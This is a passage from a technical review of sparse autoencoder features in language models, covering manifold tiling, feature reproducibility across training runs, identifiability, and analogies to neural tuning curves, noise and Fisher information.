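If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the most common manifolds take a fixed share of the dictionary as it grows, so the number of components represented grows only as $m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times larger would represent only about five times as many components. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of components grows in proportion to the dictionary.

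One manifold can be enough to cause this problem. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common component a manifold and all the others discrete. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million components. Since each discrete component needs just one feature, about 97 million features must have gone to the single manifold.

The model makes strong assumptions, including that each feature serves one component and that different components occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption violates these assumptions, and leave open whether real SAEs behave as the model describes. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05. Their estimates of $\alpha$ are much less certain. For one, they took exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 from studies of how language models improve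 with size. For another, they used how often features activate in SAEs for Gemma. Frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their definition the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which their model doesn't allow.

### Why the tiling sometimes stops

The main evidence against runaway tiling comes from another experiment, in which Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points whose distance from the centre ranged from 0.5 to 2. They varied the distance because real activations vary in strength as well as direction. The loss now stopped improving once a manifold had about twice as many features as its space had dimensions. The researchers suggest that the SAE used one feature for each direction along each axis. On a circle, this gives the four broad features described in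 the introduction.

The ideal code would not plateau there, which suggests that the encoder causes the plateau (this is again a derivation). Doubling a point's distance from the centre doubles the ideal activations, so narrow features save the same proportion as before. But in a ReLU encoder, the offset $b$ that keeps a feature narrow is the same at every distance. With the eight 135° features from above, a point at distance 0.5 along one of the decoder directions would be reconstructed at a distance of only about 0.11. Four features with $b = 0$ reconstruct every point exactly, so adding more would help little.

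Dorrell's analysis, which assumes ideal activations, also has no such plateau. In the limit of a very wide dictionary, features become more specific until each ray of data (each direction from the origin) has its own feature, and a flat disc contains infinitely many rays.

The plateau may therefore depend on the type of SAE. Michaud and colleagues saw it with ReLU SAEs and with JumpReLU SAEs, which set activations below a learned threshold to zero. Both types have fixed cut-offs. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations, whatever their size, so its features could stay equally narrow at every distance. If this reasoning is right, TopK SAEs should continue tiling where the others stop.

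Another check is to look for crowding in trained dictionaries. With 24 features on a circle, neighbouring decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Michaud and colleagues found few features with a neighbour that close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 such features, but in the one SAE they examined, the close neighbour never activated across more than 250 million tokens. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE for the image classifier InceptionV1, although some may have been duplicates. The Gemma result makes crowding on a simple circle unlikely, but the researchers were unsure what to expect from manifolds that ripple through many dimensions.

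### Comparing dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2

Leask and colleagues used their eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small to study what larger dictionaries add. They classed a feature in a larger SAE as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in a smaller one. Otherwise they called it a reconstruction feature, meaning that it represented much the same information as a feature in the smaller SAE.

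They then tested these classes by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Adding novel features generally reduced the smaller SAE's reconstruction error. Adding reconstruction features generally increased it, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. They therefore replaced groups of features in the smaller SAE with the matching reconstruction features from the larger one. By adding the novel features and then swapping the rest, they could turn one SAE into the next larger one, and the error fell on average at each step.

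At the small end of the range, many of the added features were new. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain this, since 94% of features had a close match when the researchers compared SAEs of the same size.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each decoder direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people and German. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. The parts also resembled features in smaller SAEs. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance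 in the decoder directions, so the original SAE's features were not just combinations of these parts.

Judging from the geometry, stitching and meta-SAEs could not distinguish tiling from composition on the circle. Compare a dictionary with four features, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, with one that has four more halfway between them. The feature at 45° has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with both of its neighbours in the smaller dictionary, just above the threshold, so stitching would class it as a reconstruction feature with two sources. A meta-SAE could split it into 0° and 90°, much as it might split "blue square" into "blue" and "square". But colour and shape are separate variables, while 0° and 90° are values of the same variable. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to know which variable the features follow.

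### Does the start of the line fix the features?

The character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku had much the same ranges, and widened in much the same way, in crosscoders of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues therefore called this way of dividing the curve "in some sense canonical" and concluded that the runaway tiling described by Michaud and colleagues does not happen here. They suggested this may be because the start of the line gives the features a natural anchor.

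The geometry supports part of this explanation. On a circle, an analyst can rotate all the features together without changing the loss, so two dictionaries may divide the circle at different places. A line of text has a fixed starting point, which removes this freedom. That starting point could explain why features peak at the same positions in dictionaries with the same number of features.

It doesn't explain why the number stays the same. If a quarter of the circle has one feature fixed at each end, adding a third in the middle halves the spacing and lowers the mean sum of activations from 1.273 to 1.055, while both ends remain anchored. The allocation model also gives every manifold more features as the dictionary grows, even when $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$. The number can stay the same only if extra features eventually stop helping.

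One possible reason is the plateau that Michaud and colleagues found. The character-count curve lies mostly in six dimensions, and two features per dimension would give 12, close to the ten that Gurnee and colleagues selected. This may be a coincidence, because features along six perpendicular axes would point in opposite pairs, while neighbouring features in Haiku point in similar directions. Another possibility is that finer tiling is still less useful than representing something new, because character counts matter mainly in text with a fixed line width. A much larger dictionary might yet divide the counts further.

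The widening of the ranges may not need an anchor either. When features are closely spaced on a circle, the excess activation grows roughly with the square of the spacing. The best spacing is then proportional to $p^{-1/3}$, where $p$ is how often each value occurs. If counts near 120 were one-eighth as common in the training text as counts near 20, their features should be twice as far apart. Training a dictionary on text in which all counts were equally common would test this. The widening should disappear if frequency causes it.

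Results for other variables do not settle the question. The indentation and table-row features that Bassi and Tomar studied mostly single out zero, as one might expect if the anchor matters. Bhalla and colleagues report that SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B split some parts of a manifold more finely than necessary and cover others with redundant features. A better test would compare dictionaries of several sizes on a cyclic variable with many values, such as hue. If the anchor matters, the features' positions should agree less across dictionaries than they do for character counts.

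Gurnee and colleagues did find some splitting, with three features covering the same range of about 20 to 45 characters. One was active for lines of any width, another was more active on long lines, and the third was more active near the end of the line. This looks more like combining the count with line width than tiling the counts more finely, because the features differ in the contexts where they are active, not in the counts they cover. A family can therefore gain features without its profiles becoming narrower.

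### What the number of features shows about the network

If a family of $N$ features can rebuild a manifold, the manifold needs at most $N$ dimensions, apart from a constant offset. For the character counts in Haiku, ten features give a limit of ten, reasonably close to the six dimensions that hold most of the variation. For a circle with 24 features, the limit is 24, but the circle needs only two. Counting the dimensions that the decoder directions span would give the right answer in both dictionaries.

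Four broad features already determine the angle on the circle exactly, so narrow features also don't mean that the network distinguishes values more finely. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra features a "complexity tax" on the interpretation, which an analyst can reduce by describing the curve instead.

A large family may still reflect real complexity if its members affect the network's output in different ways, as the features for "the" did in mathematical writing. If a family keeps growing and its profiles keep narrowing as the dictionary gets larger, the analyst's settings are probably the cause. If it stops growing, the limit may come from the manifold, from variation in activation strength or from the encoder.

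Comparing two networks can mislead even when their dictionaries are the same size, because each dictionary also has to represent the rest of its network's activations. If two networks represent the same circle but one represents little else, that network's dictionary has more features available for the circle. The simpler network could then have the larger family of features, with narrower profiles.

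## Units found in the brain and units chosen by the analyst

An SAE's features depend on the analyst's choice of dictionary size, architecture, loss, training text and the random seed that sets the starting weights. A neuron does not depend on any such choice by the person recording it.

A neuron exists before anyone analyses it, and other neurons receive its output. An SAE feature as such has neither property. The analyst creates it by training the SAE, and the network's later layers compute from the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, not from the feature's activation $z_i$. One property can also hold without the other. For example, a direction in activation space might strongly affect what later layers compute even if it took an SAE to find it.

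### How the encoder shapes a profile

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, borrow the term "receptive field" from neuroscience for the set of activation vectors that make a feature active. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE, a feature must also be among the $k$ strongest, so its boundary depends on the other features, and its receptive field is a set of wedges extending from the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs therefore work best for concepts that a flat boundary can separate. TopK SAEs work best for concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions, because they use the same number of features for every input.

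On the four-feature circle, allowing only the strongest feature to be active halves each feature's range, from 180° to 90°. It also makes the activation jump between 0 and 0.71 at the edge of the range, where before it fell smoothly to zero (a derivation, not a published result). The analyst makes both changes while keeping the circle, the weights and the number of features the same, though the reconstruction gets worse.

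A flat boundary can cut off only one arc of a circle, so a ReLU feature's activation around the circle has a single peak. A curve that twists through more dimensions can cross a flat boundary several times, which may be why some features for calendar years peak every ten years.

In Bhalla and colleagues' maps of the space around the days of the week, an SAE's architecture affected how it divided the space. TopK SAEs divided it by angle, while SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations (L1 SAEs) divided it with straight boundaries. But many points on these maps lie away from the activations of real prompts, so two SAEs could disagree there and still respond similarly to the seven days.

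In a TopK SAE, a feature for Wednesday also competes with the features for everything else in the sentence, so its profile can change with the surrounding words even when its own input does not. Neurons also compete, by inhibiting one another, but the brain's wiring sets the strength of that competition, whereas the analyst chooses $k$.

### What the loss and the training data contribute

A model of the hippocampus gives a clear case of a loss producing tuned units. Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024), in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, trained autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units on images from four virtual environments. The "dense" autoencoders only had to reconstruct the images. The "sparse" ones had an additional penalty,

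$$\frac{\lambda}{mn}\,\lVert I_n - Z^{\mathsf T} Z \rVert_F,$$

where $Z$ holds the activations of $n$ units on $m$ images and $I_n$ is the identity matrix. The penalty is small when different units are active on different images and all contribute equally.

Most units in the sparse autoencoders had one or two place fields, while many in the dense ones were active almost everywhere. The researchers then arranged the images on a two-dimensional map by similarity and outlined the regions that activated each unit most. The sparse units' regions tiled the map with little overlap, considerably less than the dense units' regions did. A linear readout recovered position equally well from both kinds of autoencoder, so the sparsity penalty had localized the units without adding information about position.

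The training data also affected how the units were distributed. In a version trained on sounds, the units were spread evenly across the frequency range when the training samples were. When most samples came from around 45 Hz, the units clustered there. This fits the earlier suggestion that character-count features widen along the line because high counts are rarer in the training text. The result is only a precedent, because these autoencoders learned from images and sounds, not from another network's activations, and their penalty differs from the usual SAE penalties.

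Amil and colleagues offer their model as an account of how place cells arise. If they are right, a neuron's tuning depends on an objective and on experience much as a feature's does, which weakens the distinction between found and chosen units. The remaining difference is that the analyst sets the objective for a feature, whereas an experimenter cannot retrain the same rat with a different $\lambda$ to see whether its place fields get smaller.

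An SAE's loss also contains assumptions that are easy to overlook. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Priors in Time*, interpret the loss in Bayesian terms, with the reconstruction error as the fit to the data and the sparsity penalty as a prior belief about the activations. Because the penalty adds up token by token, the prior for a passage of $T$ tokens is a product:

$$P(\mathbf{z}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{z}_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda S(\mathbf{z}_t)}.$$

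A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) treats the features on one token as independent of those on the next, but activations are far from independent across tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, up to 500 preceding tokens accounted for as much as 80% of the variance in an activation vector. The character count is an extreme case. Within a line, it rises at each token by exactly that token's length, and a standard SAE makes no use of this regularity.

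Lubana and colleagues built an alternative that splits each vector into a part predictable from the context and a remainder, and applies the sparsity constraint only to the remainder. On web text it explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE, so reconstruction quality gave no reason to prefer either method's assumptions.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

Even with every setting fixed, the features an SAE learns depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder weights and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For a small model, Pythia 160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared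 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, around 35% of the features in any one were missing from all the others.

This seems to conflict with the 94% agreement that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies reporting such high agreement used smaller dictionaries and ReLU SAEs. In their own tests, agreement was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs and fell as dictionary size increased.

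Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the effect for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often a feature had a close match in another run, again with a threshold of 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared SAE types with the same dictionary size:

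| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the SAE that reconstructs best is also the least reproducible, so an analyst who chooses by reconstruction error gives up some stability. Longer training reduces instability only up to a point, as the share of unstable features in the TopK SAE levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

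These tests can miss differences within a feature family, as the following derivation shows. If two dictionaries each tile the circle with eight evenly spaced features, and one is rotated by half a spacing, every feature is 22.5° from the nearest feature in the other dictionary. Their cosine similarity is 0.92, so the feature passes as shared even though its profile peaks in a different place. If the circle represented the week, the peak would have moved by almost half a day. Even two four-feature dictionaries would always match, because the largest possible gap is 45° and the threshold allows slightly more. Both studies compare whole dictionaries by the directions of their weights, so they do not show how well the profiles in a family reproduce.

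### Equally good answers and wrong ones

Bhalla and colleagues respond to findings of instability by arguing that several tilings can represent the same manifold, so two runs may produce different but equally valid features. This is clearly true of a circle, where a readout recovers the same angle from rotated tilings.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something similar happens in GPT-2. The decoder directions of the unstable features, which changed with the seed, were concentrated in a lower-dimensional subspace than those of the stable features. A subspace fitted to the unstable features from one run also captured those from another run well.

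To test the idea, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Rotation alone cannot explain this, because by the calculation above, evenly spaced tilings of a plane would always match. The SAEs must have represented the plane in some less orderly way. The researchers also caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

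Some differences between runs arise because one run finds a feature that another misses. In one of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in another run responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. Both may be reasonable features, but they are too different to be two ways of dividing the same curve.

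Instability can also indicate a problem that explanation scores do not detect. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatically written explanations of those features could still score well, so a plausible explanation did not guarantee that a feature would reappear.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) take a stricter view in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. If the aim is to find the network's true mechanism and two SAEs propose different ones, they "surely cannot both be correct". This conflicts with Bhalla and colleagues' reply only if both concern the same claim. Two rotated tilings can both correctly describe a circle, but they can't both be correct lists of the parts that the network computes with. Calling them equally valid therefore keeps the features as valid coordinates but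 gives up the idea that each one is a unit of the network in the way a neuron is a unit of the brain.

### Conditions under which two runs must agree

A model is identifiable if enough data determines its solution, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the features. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs on this point in *From superposition to sparse codes*, arguing that sparse coding can recover the variables behind the data. They assume that only a few of these variables are active at a time and that the network represents them linearly. Under further conditions, each activation vector then has only one sufficiently sparse explanation.

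Such results don't apply well to continuous variables. One recent proof that Dorrell cites requires that features be very sparse and that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Neighbouring values on a circle violate the second condition because their directions are similar, which makes their dot products positive.

Nelson and colleagues prove that even a fully reproducible dictionary need not determine the activations. The circle with eight features is an example (the numbers here are derived). The point at 30° can be reconstructed exactly as 0.37 times the 0° direction plus 0.71 times the 45° direction, or as 0.87 times the 0° direction plus 0.50 times the 90° direction. A penalty on the sum of activations favours the first combination, which totals 1.07 against 1.37, but a limit of two active features favours neither. Two SAEs could therefore have identical decoder directions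 but different activation profiles.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree on both. Reconstruction must be accurate, features must occur in varied combinations, and the active features must be distinct enough to satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 \le \lVert D\mathbf{z}\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert^2.$$

Here $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions, and $\mathbf{z}$ can have any values on the features that are active on either of two randomly chosen inputs. The smaller $\delta$ is, the closer these features' directions are to perpendicular.

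A tiled circle fails this test. Two inputs often activate three or more features between them, and any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so $D\mathbf{z}$ can be zero when $\mathbf{z}$ is not. This forces $\delta$ to be at least 1, which makes the lower bound trivial. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is more likely to pass, because two counts activate about four features between them, and four directions can be linearly independent in six dimensions. This may partly explain why those features had such similar ranges in crosscoders of different sizes. However, neighbouring features on the curve point in similar directions, so $\delta$ cannot be small.

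Two training runs can produce similar SAE dictionaries but different activations. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia 160M. After matching, the decoder directions of two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But of the features active on an input in at least one run, only about 40% were active in both. The second figure matters more for the comparison with tuning curves because it concerns activation profiles.

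Allowing negative activations raised the overlap to 63%. Adding a regularizer for $\delta$ and a multi-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error but reduced the overlap to about 38%. The same combination had produced almost perfect agreement on artificial data with randomly drawn features. Nelson and colleagues attribute the failure on Pythia to the difficulty of training rather than a limit of the encoder.

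### Choices that neuroscientists make

Neuroscientists also make choices before they draw a tuning curve. An electrode near several cells picks up spikes from all of them, and a procedure called spike sorting assigns each spike to a cell, mainly by the shape of its waveform. Sorting can merge two cells into one apparent cell whose tuning curve has two peaks, or split one cell into two. Researchers may then drop cells that rarely fire or show no tuning, just as Gurnee and colleagues kept only features with smooth profiles. Researchers also choose the stimuli, and if they test a cell only with striped patterns, they can only find tuning to properties of striped patterns.

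Single cells differ in kind from SAE features. An experimenter's choices affect which cells a study reports and how accurately it describes them, but not how many cells there are. If spike sorting merges two cells, an electrode inside one of them can reveal the mistake. No comparable measurement could show that a circle in a model's activations really has eight features rather than 24.

Extracted components differ from sparse-autoencoder features in degree. Neuroscientists often summarise a large recording with components, each a weighted sum of many neurons' responses, and the analyst chooses the method and how many components to keep. Klindt and colleagues report from earlier work that similar combinations of units in artificial networks, which they call virtual neurons, were on average easier to interpret than single units. Components can be as arbitrary as features. For example, when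 points are spread evenly around a circle, their variance is the same in every direction, so any pair of perpendicular axes is an equally valid result of principal component analysis.

Another objection is that neurons may not be the brain's natural units either. Many neurons respond to combinations of variables, a property called mixed selectivity, so a tuning curve for one variable describes only part of what such a neuron does. Lubana and colleagues point to neuroscientists who call for studying the geometry of whole populations instead of treating neurons as independent detectors of single features.

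Artificial neurons can be less reproducible than SAE features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of toy networks, differing only in their seed, to represent 64 sparse variables with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They compared how each neuron weighted the variables that both networks represented. For almost every neuron, the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. When they compared SAE features instead, the networks with 16 or 32 neurons agreed much better. Those with 8 neurons agreed less, perhaps because the two networks in a pair had few variables in common.

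Mixed selectivity weakens the claim that each neuron represents one thing, but it doesn't affect the two claims at the start of this section. A neuron with mixed responses still exists without an analyst and still sends its own spikes to other cells. An SAE feature might be easier to interpret than such a neuron and still lack a physical output.

### What later layers receive

A feature can nevertheless affect the rest of the network through its decoder direction. Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights $\mathbf{w}$. Writing $\mathbf{x}$ as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error $\mathbf{e}$, the unit's input is

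$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \sum_i z_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{e}.$$

A feature's contribution to a unit's input is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the unit's weights. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any dictionary, regardless of quality.

Different dictionaries therefore attribute the same input to different features. For the point at 30° on the circle, a unit with weights $\mathbf{w} = (1, 0)$ receives an input of 0.87. With features at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, all of that input comes from the feature at 0°. If the four features are rotated by 45°, the one at 45° contributes 0.68 and the one at 315° contributes 0.18, which sum to the same 0.87 before rounding. A neuron's input is also a weighted sum, but each term in it comes from a real synapse that an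 experimenter could in principle cut.

Showing that a network relies on particular features requires changing them. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activation vectors with SAE reconstructions that left out some features, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing stable features did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the unstable features were active a little under half as often, so their greater number more than made up for their rarity. The stable features evidently carry much of what later layers use. But the researchers removed features in groups drawn from the whole dictionary, so the result does not show that each feature functions as a separate unit in the network.

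Changing a single feature in a family can also create activations that the network would not produce itself. At 30° on the four-feature circle, the first two activations are 0.87 and 0.50. Setting the first to zero moves the vector to (0, 0.50), halfway to the centre. Doubling the second moves it to (0.87, 1.00), well outside the circle. No angle would give either point. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering a model through single features is often ineffective or brittle. In their successful interventions, they moved the vector from one day's average towards the next day's.

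Stimulating a single neuron could also create a pattern of activity that no natural stimulus produces, but the experimenter has still changed the firing of one cell. An analyst who turns up one feature may change others too. In the eight-feature ReLU SAE that reconstructs the circle exactly, adding half of the 45° direction to the vector at 30° raises the 45° feature's activation by 0.25, half the intended amount, and raises the activations of the features at 0° and 90° by 0.18 each. Moving the angle from 30° to 60° without leaving the circle requires changing several activations together, in proportions that depend on the shape of the curve.

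## What takes the place of noise in a deterministic network

Neuroscientists judge how precisely a population of neurons represents a variable by comparing how much the average responses change when the variable changes with how much the responses vary when it stays the same. A feature has an average response, its activation profile, but its activation is the same every time a prompt is repeated. (A chatbot can answer the same question in different ways because the software picks each next word partly at random, but only after the network has computed its activations for the text so far.) To apply the same method to features, an analyst therefore has to specify some other source of variation.

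### Noise and noise correlation

Trial-to-trial variability is the variation in a neuron's response across repeats of the same stimulus. Under the Poisson model, the variance of the spike count equals its mean, so a neuron that fires 20 spikes on average has a standard deviation of about 4.5. Real neurons follow this rule only roughly. When they depart from it, the variance tends to exceed the mean, according to *Transformations of sensory information in the brain suggest changing criteria for optimality*.

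Neurons' responses can also vary together, and a noise correlation is the correlation between two neurons' trial-by-trial variations "at fixed stimulus attributes" (*Neural population coding*). A signal correlation compares their average responses across different stimuli, so it measures how similar their tuning is. Two cells that both prefer vertical edges have a positive signal correlation. If they also tend to fire more than usual on the same trials, they have a positive noise correlation.

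### Fisher information

Fisher information combines tuning and noise in one number. Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown (2013), in *The sign rule and beyond*, use a linear version, which measures how well a weighted sum of the responses can separate two similar stimuli:

$$J(s) = \mathbf{f}'(s)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma(s)^{-1}\, \mathbf{f}'(s).$$

Here $\mathbf{f}'(s)$ lists the slopes of the neurons' tuning curves at the stimulus value $s$. The matrix $\Sigma(s)$ has each neuron's noise variance on its diagonal and the noise covariance of each pair of neurons off the diagonal. For a single neuron, the formula reduces to the squared slope divided by the variance. For a population, $J$ is large if a small change in the stimulus moves the average responses a long way compared with the noise in that direction.

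The smallest difference an observer can detect is at least $C/\sqrt{J}$, where, in Kriegeskorte and Wei, the constant $C$ depends on how an experimenter defines detection. The examples below use $C = 1$, which makes this bound the smallest standard deviation that an unbiased estimate of $s$ could have.

This example calculation for the cricket's wind-sensitive neurons assumes Poisson noise. Suppose the wind comes from 105° and the neurons fire for one second. The 45° neuron fires 20 spikes on average, and its tuning curve has a slope of 34.6 spikes per radian, so it contributes $34.6^2/20 = 60$ to the Fisher information. The 135° neuron fires more, about 35 spikes, but contributes only about 12 because its tuning curve is flatter near its peak. If the neurons' noise is independent, the contributions add up to 72, which gives a threshold of 0.118 radians, or 6.8°.

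Hu and colleagues require the responses to vary at least a little in every direction, since $J$ could otherwise be infinite. A deterministic network doesn't meet this condition, because its activations are identical each time it runs the same prompt. Every entry of $\Sigma$ is therefore zero, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse and $J$ is undefined. Letting the noise shrink towards zero doesn't help, because $J$ then grows without limit for any two values of $s$ that produce different activations, however similar they are.

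### Context variability

Many passages have a token that ends at character 42 of a line. The activations on those tokens differ because the surrounding words differ. This context variability remains when the variable of interest is fixed, so it plays the same role in the formula as neural noise. An analyst can compute the covariance of the feature activations across many such tokens and use it as $\Sigma$.

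Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to read the character count from Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, one probe for each count. The probes had a root mean squared error of 5 characters, which the researchers took as a sign of "some intrinsic noise" in the representation. If the probes' estimates were unbiased, the activation vector's Fisher information about the count would have to average at least $1/5^2 = 0.04$ per squared character. The information probably falls as the count rises, because the probes responded to wider ranges at higher counts.

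This error comes from a calculation that gives the same result every time, so it lacks the randomness that the word "noise" suggests. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer estimate the character count roughly as the number of tokens times the average token length, about four characters, then correct for recent tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five of these heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers together reach 0.97. A line of unusual words could therefore skew the estimate in the same way on every run. Gurnee and colleagues also built "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the model's counting by diverting particular attention heads.

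Neuroscience has a close precedent for treating such variation as noise. Klam, Zemel and Pouget (2008), in *Population Coding with Motion Energy Filters*, simulated 125 motion detectors modelled on cells in the visual cortex. The detectors had no internal noise, so the same moving image always gave the same responses. The responses varied because Klam and colleagues showed the detectors many different images moving in the same direction at the same speed. The images were striped gratings with random pixel noise, patterns of random dots, or patches of outdoor photographs. They called this variation "external noise", but noted that it carries information about other properties of the image, such as luminance and texture.

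This noise was quite unlike the noise in the standard model of a population. For a given direction of motion, responses to natural images were extremely skewed, because a detector often responded weakly and occasionally very strongly. The variance grew roughly with the square of the mean, whereas in a Poisson model it grows in proportion to the mean. The average correlation between detectors' responses was 0.38 for natural images and 0.05 for gratings. SAE features probably have similarly skewed responses, because most of them are inactive on most inputs.

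Ignoring the correlations made readouts much worse. Klam and colleagues fitted a linear readout to data in which they had shuffled each detector's responses across trials, which removes the correlations but leaves each detector's average and variance unchanged. On the original responses, this readout recovered 50% of the Fisher information for gratings, 12% for dots and 7% for natural images. On natural images, accuracy at telling two nearby directions apart fell from 83% to 54%, barely better than guessing. Testing only pairs of detectors would have missed the problem. In a test with gratings, ignoring correlations preserved at least 90% of the information for most pairs, but at most about half for the whole population.

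Context variability also depends on the dataset. In Bhalla and colleagues' prompts about days of the week, only the time of day would contribute to $\Sigma$. The same features would vary much more in ordinary prose, which would probably lower $J$. Average responses can also change with the dataset. In Klam and colleagues' simulation, a detector's tuning curve had one peak for gratings but two for random dots, each 90° from its preferred direction. An analyst who reports $J$ for a feature family therefore needs to say which texts it was measured on, just as with an activation profile.

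### Interference between features

Features share the dimensions of the activation space, so the vector one feature adds can raise or lower the activation of another. Two kinds of this interference affect Fisher information differently.

Interference within a family changes the average response. For example, the ringing that Gurnee and colleagues found among character-count features makes a probe for one count respond slightly to some more distant counts. Because this extra response appears whenever the line reaches those counts, it changes the shape of the activation profile, and so its slope $\mathbf{f}'$, without adding any variance at a fixed count. The network can also suppress the effects of this interference. When attention heads compare the count with the line width, a softmax gives the most weight to the highest scores, which makes the comparison robust to the weaker side peaks.

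Interference from features outside the family adds variance, because different passages activate different features. A rough calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows that this interference can be substantial. Suppose 50 unrelated features are active on a token, each adding a vector of length 1 in a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. Along any given direction, each vector's contribution has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or about 0.016. The total contribution of all 50 has a standard deviation of $0.016 \times \sqrt{50}$, or about 0.11.

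This interference is similar to the noise that neurons receive from shared inputs. Two features with similar encoder weights pick up similar interference, so their variation is correlated. Unlike neural noise, the interference is fixed once the other active features are known, so a readout with access to those features could subtract it. Real feature directions are also not random. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace spanned by a few features may also contain many others. They consider this less likely for the character count, because its subspace is active on so many tokens that sharing it would often cause interference.

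External interference is therefore one cause of context variability, so $\Sigma$ measured across contexts already includes it. Adding a separate term for it would count the same variation twice.

### Reconstruction error

An SAE's reconstruction error, $\mathbf{e}$, looks like the noise term in the model of a neuron, since both are what remains after subtracting what the model explains.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE error is often easy to predict from the activation vector, whereas true noise would be hard to predict. They tested SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activation vectors. A linear function of the vector explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and another explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector itself. Larger SAEs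 also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues suggest that the linearly predictable part of the error contains features that the SAE has not yet learned. The rest seems to be different, since new SAEs trained on it reconstructed it less well and found less interpretable features. As the dictionary grew at fixed sparsity, this second part stayed about the same size in the middle layers they studied. When the researchers replaced activation vectors with SAE reconstructions, both parts of the error made next-token predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size.

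Earlier in 2024, Gurnee had called SAE errors "pathological", because replacing an activation vector with its reconstruction harmed predictions more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. Engels and colleagues cite follow-up work in which this effect disappeared when the random direction was instead the difference between two real activation vectors. If that result holds generally, SAE errors are more like a change of context than evenly spread noise.

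Reconstruction quality doesn't reliably show what a model can still do. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a personal research log, reports that as models get larger, an SAE can explain a larger share of the variance in their activations while the models' predictions from the reconstructions get worse. It attributes the rise in explained variance to the larger variance of the activations. The log is weaker evidence than a published study, but it agrees with Engels and colleagues that small errors can matter.

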